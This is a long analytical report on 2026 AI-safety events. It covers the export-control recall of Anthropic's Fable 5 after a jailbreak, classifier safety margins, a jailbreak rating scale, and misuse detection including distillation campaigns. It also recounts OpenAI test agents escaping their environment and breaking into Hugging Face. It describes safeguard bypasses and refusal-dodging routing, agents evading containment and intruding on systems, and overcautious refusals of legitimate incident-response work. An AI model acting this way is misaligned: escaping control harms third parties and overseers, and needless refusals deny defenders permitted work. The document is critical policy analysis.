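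The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models that evening and kept its other models available.

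On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for about three of its first 22 days.

The recall worked on a technical level. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Anthropic couldn't take back answers the model had already given, but it keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so it could at least look for other people who had used the same bypass.

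### How a safety margin works

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and runs classifiers that check both requests and answers. When a classifier blocks either, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

Harmful and harmless requests can look the same. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, so a classifier can only estimate how risky each request is. The developer chooses the level of estimated risk above which the classifier blocks a request.

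Suppose that a classifier scores 1,000 requests about computer security from 0 to 100, and that 20 of them are harmful. The results might look like this:

| The classifier blocks scores above | Harmful requests blocked, of 20 | Harmless requests blocked, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 10 |
| 50 | 18 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 250 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 50 stops three more harmful requests and blocks 50 more harmless ones. Lowering it from 50 to 20 stops only two more harmful requests and blocks another 190 harmless ones. The last few harmful requests look the most innocent, and many ordinary requests look just like them. At the lowest cut-off, more than nine out of ten blocked requests are harmless.

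If the developer thinks that requests become worrying at a score of 50 but blocks everything above 20, the range between the two is its safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier has scored too low, as well as some jailbreaks. If a jailbreak's wording lowers a request's score from 70 to 45, for example, the request would get past a cut-off of 50 but not one of 20.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. At launch, it reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes sessions spent writing letters or planning holidays, so it understates the effect on security professionals. Some of them complained publicly that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work.

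A more accurate classifier can improve both columns of the table at once. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* describes how Anthropic's researchers tested an earlier version of this approach in 2025. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by less than 1%, although running the model took nearly 24% more computing.

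Fable 5's biology safeguards improved in a similar way after the launch. Anthropic first blocked almost all biology requests, then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to the weaker model, so professional biologists benefited much less than people asking about their blood tests.

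### The repair

For the June repair, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the Amazon researchers' technique, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company worked with the US government on the repair, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the whole model had to stay offline for more than two weeks.

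The 99% figure covers one technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. It is also a rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 70 of them would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of blocked requests might draw attention. Anthropic also thinks the rare answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

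The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had in effect widened its safety margin again, which inconvenienced users who had nothing to do with the bypass.

Fable 5's weights still contain the same hacking ability as Mythos 5's, because the repair consists of a classifier placed between the model and its users. Anthropic could finish the repair quickly because it avoided training a behaviour out of the model, an unreliable process. The same repair would fail for an open-weight model, whose users can leave the classifier out.

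Later tests by the non-profit FAR.AI suggest that Fable 5's safeguards are hard to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after Fable 5 returned, estimated the cost to an attacker of a universal jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also closed, could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Keeping the weights private made strong safeguards possible, but two of these four developers had not built them.

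### What weaker models could do

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If this is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and done the same work that night, and no American order could have taken that model away.

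Anthropic had strong reason to want this result, and it did not say whether it had shown the weaker models where to look, as Stanislav Fort did in his tests. But others agreed with Anthropic on the main point. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that by all accounts the abilities in question were not cutting-edge. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought that Amazon's researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask.

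Anthropic said the bypass reached only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. This fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit, because the detailed list of safeguards that Anthropic published after the relaunch classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The company's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the identification of minor flaws, while its account of 30 June included the exploit. If Haiku could write the same exploit, it was still a poor reason for a recall, but the safeguards had failed to block something they were meant to block.

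The repair has the same limited value as the recall. A request that the new classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the flaws and produce the exploit, so the user may get much the same answer unless Opus's own safeguards intervene. Anthropic later stopped trying to block part of this work. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could be used to search for software flaws, but not to develop exploits, and that its cyber safeguards would interrupt programmers about 60% less often.

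The government's best defence is that it could not have known all this on 12 June. A narrow bypass might have been the first sign of a wider one, and Fable 5 had the hacking skills of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Suspending a model while experts check is a sensible use of the power to recall it. But running the same tasks on Kimi K2.7 should take days at most, and the order contained no test that Anthropic could pass to have the suspension lifted.

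### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic called the bypass minor and Sacks compared it to a weapon, and they had no agreed way to settle the matter. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
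- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the final level, for example when nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall.

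Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have earned a high rating if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon bypass would also score 0 under that rule, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair. A company that has just lost its main product for 19 days has an obvious motive to propose such a rule. But I would not hold that against the rule, because recalling one model protects nobody from something that several others will also do.

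Because the baseline moves, more jailbreaks of closed models score 0 each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, even though the jailbreaks themselves have not changed. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss had the same weakness, because it became stronger when competitors published their own models. A developer could truthfully rate every jailbreak as minor while the help available to attackers kept growing.

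The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a very similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each of the four parts from 0 to 3 and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain still matters most. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores 0 may still need fixing through a company's ordinary procedures. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

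Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, support a shared scale for grading jailbreaks but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate them. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them and tell every affected developer. They also credit Anthropic with letting anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement, through a channel it opened after the suspension. Anthropic has no equally open channel for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

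### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal authority was plausible but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

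The weights fit export law best, since they are technology that someone could send abroad. But Fable 5's users never received the weights; they sent text to Anthropic's servers and got text back. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule that treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release. The government could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary programs, yet the rule expressly excludes compiled programs.

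The letter also covered every foreign national, although the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

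Other critics objected to the process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and that it was unclear why it had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, which made people suspicious. The R Street Institute warned that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it disliked. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear standards and a transparent procedure.

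These doubts made no difference on the evening of 12 June. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a company with only 90 minutes to comply will switch off its model before disputing the demand.

### One supplier and one government

The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen to help, when most of the flaws they had reported were still unpatched. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, and President Trump refused. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

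The order could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein noted that barring foreign employees from a model may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

Fable 5 returned on terms the government can enforce. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was no longer the only company under government pressure.

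This dependence matters more for some flaws than for others. If a bypass gave thousands of people a working attack on power grids that no other model could produce, the benefit of a shutdown within hours would far outweigh 19 days of lost service. The recall over the flaw that Amazon found took the model away from customers but deprived attackers of almost nothing. The people who can shut a model down may have to decide before they know which kind of flaw they are facing.

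Customers can partly protect themselves by keeping a second model ready. In June, most of Anthropic's customers were able to fall back on Opus 4.8, but a broader order could cover all of a company's models, or those of several American companies. A bank in Frankfurt that wants a backup no government can switch off has to download one in advance, and most of the strongest models it could download are Chinese.

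## How closed developers detect and stop misuse

Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, but a developer that hosts its model can also look for misuse itself. Every request passes through its servers, along with details of who paid for the account and where the connection came from. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on the misuse they catch this way. These reports are the best evidence that closed developers notice and stop serious misuse, although the companies are describing their own work.

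### From a flagged request to a ban

Classifiers block some dangerous requests as they arrive. Anthropic also monitors Claude for misuse after conversations have taken place. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads also come from its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity and, if the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the safeguards, and sometimes inform governments or other companies. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and said it had found them through a mix of automated safeguards and human investigation.

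Closed developers need people to help detect misuse because a single request often looks innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian user who was building spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less reliable when the user split the work into small tasks across several sessions. In another case, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who knew that the apps promised human company could see the fraud.

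Investigators look for links between accounts, such as a shared internet connection. If they can trace a group of accounts to one organisation, they can ban all the accounts at once. Anthropic can also require users it suspects of misuse to prove their identity. This works less well when attackers use a real customer's account. In one case, hackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations through Claude.

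### Research that could support biological weapons

The 154-page September publication covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Five of the cases concern biology. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It described the users as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

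| Subject of the research | What the biology classifier did | How long the use went on |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Blocked all the requests that started the investigation | Not disclosed |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Several weeks |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed it | About an hour for one grant application |
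| Venoms | Allowed most of it | Not disclosed |
| Redesigned toxins | Allowed most of it | Not disclosed |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The work was to take place at a military research institute, which prompted Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform disguised the scientists' locations and sent traffic through a service that kept no record of its content. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

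Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for diverting biology requests to more permissive models, because the platform's developer presented the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers from the research. Anthropic was still banning accounts when it published the case.

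The bird flu case is better evidence for closed development. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. If the strongest model had been available for download, the researcher could have run it without the classifiers.

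The other three cases are harder to count as successes. The poxvirus application passed the classifier because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic traced the account's logins to connections also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The toxin researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, so that work had probably gone on for months.

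Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, a rule that scientists doing the same research in a supported country would not have broken. The biology classifier was designed to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and Anthropic concedes that no classifier can reliably tell what an expert intends. It now thinks advanced biology help is safe only through programmes that check who users are.

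These cases do not show that Claude helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outside biologists cannot check how it classified the projects, because it has not published the conversations.

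### Influence campaigns

OpenAI also looks for covert campaigns to sway public opinion. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The accounts originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to write, but it needs other sources to learn how many people read the result. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Banning these people from ChatGPT does not take down their websites or remove what they have already posted.

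Influence operators often use several companies' tools, so each company sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption. Its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model. Developers can partly make up for their limited view by sharing what they find. In the dating-app case, Anthropic notified the companies whose models had supplied the pictures and some of the messages.

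### Copying Claude through fake accounts

Distillation campaigns are a severe test of monitoring because they need a huge number of answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba, and Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* describes a letter to senators and White House officials alleging 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

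Anthropic has not disclosed how long it took to notice the alleged campaign. Reuters reported that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and that the letter was dated 10 June, so Anthropic knew within seven weeks of the start. Detection might have taken a while because the activity on each account could have looked ordinary. Divided evenly, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

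Anthropic's figures in September were much higher:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

By the end of July, Alibaba had made more than 120 million exchanges beyond those in the June letter, even if all of the letter's exchanges took place in May or later. Either most of the campaign happened after Anthropic had complained to Washington, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

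Blocking particular kinds of answer seems to have worked better than banning accounts. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable 5's safeguards. Its staff then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Strong safeguards on one closed model could not keep such skills out of an open-weight model when a competitor's model could supply them. Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about biology or hacking.

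Alibaba did not comment to Bloomberg, which published Eastland's account, and did not immediately respond to Reuters. The denials came from the Chinese government. In July, after American accusations against Moonshot, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against Alibaba and several other companies. The ministry called them groundless, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), and Alibaba again did not immediately respond.

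The agencies' support makes the allegations more credible, but nobody outside the company can check the account logs behind Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also wants Washington to act against these competitors. An independent auditor could test the allegations fairly by examining a sample of the accounts to see whether the evidence points to Alibaba.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

Anthropic could describe these campaigns in detail because it could read the requests sent to Claude. It alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Almost 300,000 requests reached Anthropic this way in ten days. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An engineer had revealed working passwords from several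 large Chinese companies. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests too, including some that exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

If this is true, Moonshot and DeepSeek broke their customers' trust, and Anthropic discovered it by inspecting its traffic. But the inspection also gave an American company access to secrets from people who had never chosen to use its product. Ordinary customers face a milder version of this problem. A scientist with unpublished results or a lawyer with a client's documents has to trust that the developer's staff look only with good reason, and has no way to check.

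Some businesses use services that promise zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital may need such a promise before it can send patient records. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its traffic. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require keeping some data, and investigators would probably struggle to piece together weeks of harmless-looking requests without it. A developer could limit the loss of privacy by keeping data only for risky subjects, deleting it after a fixed period and recording each time an employee opens a conversation. Customers would still have to trust the developer to follow these rules unless an outsider audited it.

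Anthropic also argues that scientists' disclosures to Claude can help governments understand and prepare for biological threats. That is probably true, but it gives scientists outside the United States another reason to avoid American services. Many would only be protecting ordinary research, and they could keep it private by running a capable open-weight model on their own computers.

Fighting distillation can harm honest users in another way. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and might never find out why.

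### Why closed models have more reported cases

CBS News pointed out that Anthropic could reveal the biological research partly because it runs Claude on a closed system. The publisher of a downloaded model cannot see users' conversations with it. Researchers may find an altered copy on a website, or police may find one on a suspect's computer, but neither will see most of what people do with it.

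The expected number of public reports of misuse is M × d × p, where M is the number of cases that occur, d is the share of those cases that somebody detects, and p is the share of detected cases that somebody publishes.

Suppose that 100 groups misuse a closed model. Its developer detects 40 of them and publishes 10 cases. Another 300 groups misuse a downloaded model, but victims and police detect only six and publicise three. The closed model has more than three times as many reported cases, even though three times as many groups misused the downloaded one. But there could also be three reported cases if only 30 groups had misused the downloaded model, so the lack of reports doesn't show that open-weight models are worse either.

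Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, and WDBO noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Publishing alarming cases can persuade investors that a developer's monitoring works and politicians that the danger is real. It can also embarrass the developer, so Anthropic deserves some credit for including the operator who returned within days. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its own platform, but its competitors may have had such cases too.

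Comparisons between models from one developer need the same caution. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the nine months it covered. The models' safeguards probably contributed to this, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those months, while the weaker models were available throughout.

A developer can also succeed in banning a user without ending that user's project. Krikorian argued that revoking access affects only a company's own customers, and several of Anthropic's cases fit that argument. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built simulation tools that worked offline without it. A Chinese researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while planning attacks on air defences. Anthropic could cut off both users' access to Claude, but it could not see what they did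 next. To judge how much a ban achieved, investigators would need to know how well the user's other tools could replace Claude.

### What hosts and model-sharing sites can see

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it. Many customers use open-weight models through such a host because the strongest ones need expensive hardware. The host receives the same prompts and account details as a closed developer would, so it can screen requests, keep logs, look for linked accounts and ban customers. Xiaomi evidently had full records of its users' conversations, since Anthropic accuses it of replaying them through Claude to produce training data.

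Each host of an open model, however, decides for itself how much to monitor. A customer banned by one host can move to another that offers the same model, or download the model and run it without a host. To catch distillation, the US agencies recommended that model developers, cloud companies and the services that route requests to many models share information about suspicious accounts. This could also help hosts recognise customers whom another host had banned for misuse.

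A model-sharing site such as Hugging Face sees much less than a closed developer does. It knows who uploaded a model, how they described it and how often people downloaded it. It can scan files for malicious code, require users to request access, and remove models that break its rules. But it doesn't receive prompts from people who run the files elsewhere, so it cannot tell whether a safety researcher or a criminal downloaded them.

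A site that hosts models can look for those built to comply with harmful requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". But removing every altered model would also affect people who want one that will discuss crime in a novel or analyse malware. A site could concentrate on altered versions of the most capable models, where missing one would matter most.

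## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their customers for misuse, but in July 2026 the harm came from OpenAI's own testing. Models the company was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible.

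OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can build attacks, and had switched off its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents running on these models executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking benchmarks, and had left the public models alone, according to the forensic summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

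### Who noticed what, and when

This sequence comes mainly from the two companies' own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | One team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
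| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 9 July | First recorded action of the attack | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into the company's main systems | |
| 13 July | Staff cut off the agents' access | |
| 16 July | The company publishes the intrusion, culprit unknown | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
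| 20 July | Staff recognise stolen credentials that OpenAI has found | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the break-in. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the date of detection only as "earlier this week", but it must have been by Monday 13 July, when the company cut off the agents, which had spent the weekend moving through its systems. The company's fixes included making sure that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that it could have responded sooner.

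OpenAI had more warning but made less use of it. On 27 June its on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July other staff found a much more serious compromise, repaired it and resumed testing two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July problem did not know that the agents had been communicating, or did not see why it mattered, although another team had watched the agents communicate in May.

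Both companies published quickly once they knew what had happened. Hugging Face took three days after cutting off the agents, and OpenAI took one day after connecting the attack to its models. But OpenAI failed to notice its own models' attack while it was happening, or for a week afterwards.

OpenAI's first account was more favorable to the company than its later one. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The technical report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the earlier Hugging Face break-in while investigating that attack.

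### What outsiders could not have known

Hugging Face's notice left open whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 20 July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In fact, no human had ordered the attack. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people might well have blamed criminals with a downloaded model, and the case could have become an argument against open weights.

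Hugging Face might eventually have identified the culprit itself, because its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. But only OpenAI could have revealed that the main model was unknown to the public, that the model's usual safeguards were off, or that staff had seen warning signs since May.

OpenAI needed help from Hugging Face too. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and from this, both companies inferred that they were probably investigating the same incident. Without the 16 July notice, OpenAI would still have found the credentials but would have had less reason to suspect a major intrusion.

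Even after the admission, basic facts came out slowly. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face supplied dates a few days later in a detailed account that included code and system records. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on 26 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it was almost all text and left out the prompt the agents had received.

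### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events to learn how the attacker had got in, which credentials it had taken and which actions had done harm. Staff first sent the records to closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and malicious code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

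Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The model also helped staff decipher most of the attacker's encrypted commands. The company estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

The time saved came from using AI instead of analysing the records by hand. Hugging Face did not compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model that would perform the analysis, which might have been just as fast. But the confidentiality benefit depended on having the weights. The records contained working credentials and detailed information about the company's weaknesses, and none of this left its systems. Sending the records to OpenAI for analysis would have given the evidence to the company whose models had attacked Hugging Face.

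Rob T. Lee, a security specialist writing for the training company SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the agents had left benchmark code that looked just like real malware. Even after the analysis, the responders could not be sure which was which, so replacing the machines was safer than relying on a reconstruction of events.

### What the refusals prove

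Delangue, who heads a company built around open models, told Forlini that they let his team investigate "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks used the case to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is about how strict closed models should be, since Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards without publishing any weights.

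Hugging Face was more careful in its own notice, describing the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company also passed its experience on to the providers. It advised choosing a capable model before an incident, checking that it works, and being ready to run it on one's own machines.

The case is strong evidence that a closed model can fail a defender who needs it. Hugging Face is a well-known company with a legitimate purpose, but it could not get the help it needed from two of the best models available.

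The intrusion is weaker evidence for the July letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, and the attacker's main model was an unreleased one from OpenAI. Hugging Face could still use GLM-5.2 to work out what the agents had done. It needed a fairly good model that would comply with its requests, and it had one because Z.ai had published the weights a month earlier. A ban on Chinese models would have taken GLM-5.2 away, but a decision to withhold the next, stronger model would not have.

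Other defensive work may need a more capable model. A company looking for unknown flaws in its own systems before such agents find them would benefit from a model that can search as well as they do. Hugging Face also had expensive hardware and staff who work with open models every day. A hospital that suffered the same attack could download the same model but might have nobody who knew how to run it. It would probably have to rent a hosted copy and lose some confidentiality.

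### Whether vetted access would have worked in time

Closed developers can also give defenders a version of the model with looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a programme to do this in February 2026, but Hugging Face joined it only after OpenAI discovered what its models had done. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, was therefore a little unfair when she complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

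If Hugging Face had enrolled in the spring and tested the model on old attack records, vetted access might well have been enough. Applying during the attack would have been much less likely to work. OpenAI reviews each request, may ask about the applicant's organisation and intended work, and does not approve everyone. The agents took less than 13 hours, over a weekend, to get from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters. Lee advised, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A post-mortem he helped write recommends the same thing.

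OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme within about a day of connecting the two incidents. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and begun its reconstruction with open models. OpenAI had an unusual reason to hurry, so its speed is weak evidence of how long an ordinary victim would wait.

Vetted access can also reduce confidentiality. An earlier version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable, and required customers to let the company retain data. A victim might reasonably hesitate to let another company store its stolen passwords during an attack.

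Anthropic has since made its programme better suited to this kind of work, and its Defense Access tier explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. The safeguards may still interrupt malware analysis by customers outside the programme, and Anthropic tells security professionals among them to apply. The programme should therefore help organisations that plan ahead, which they would also need to do to use an open-weight model well.

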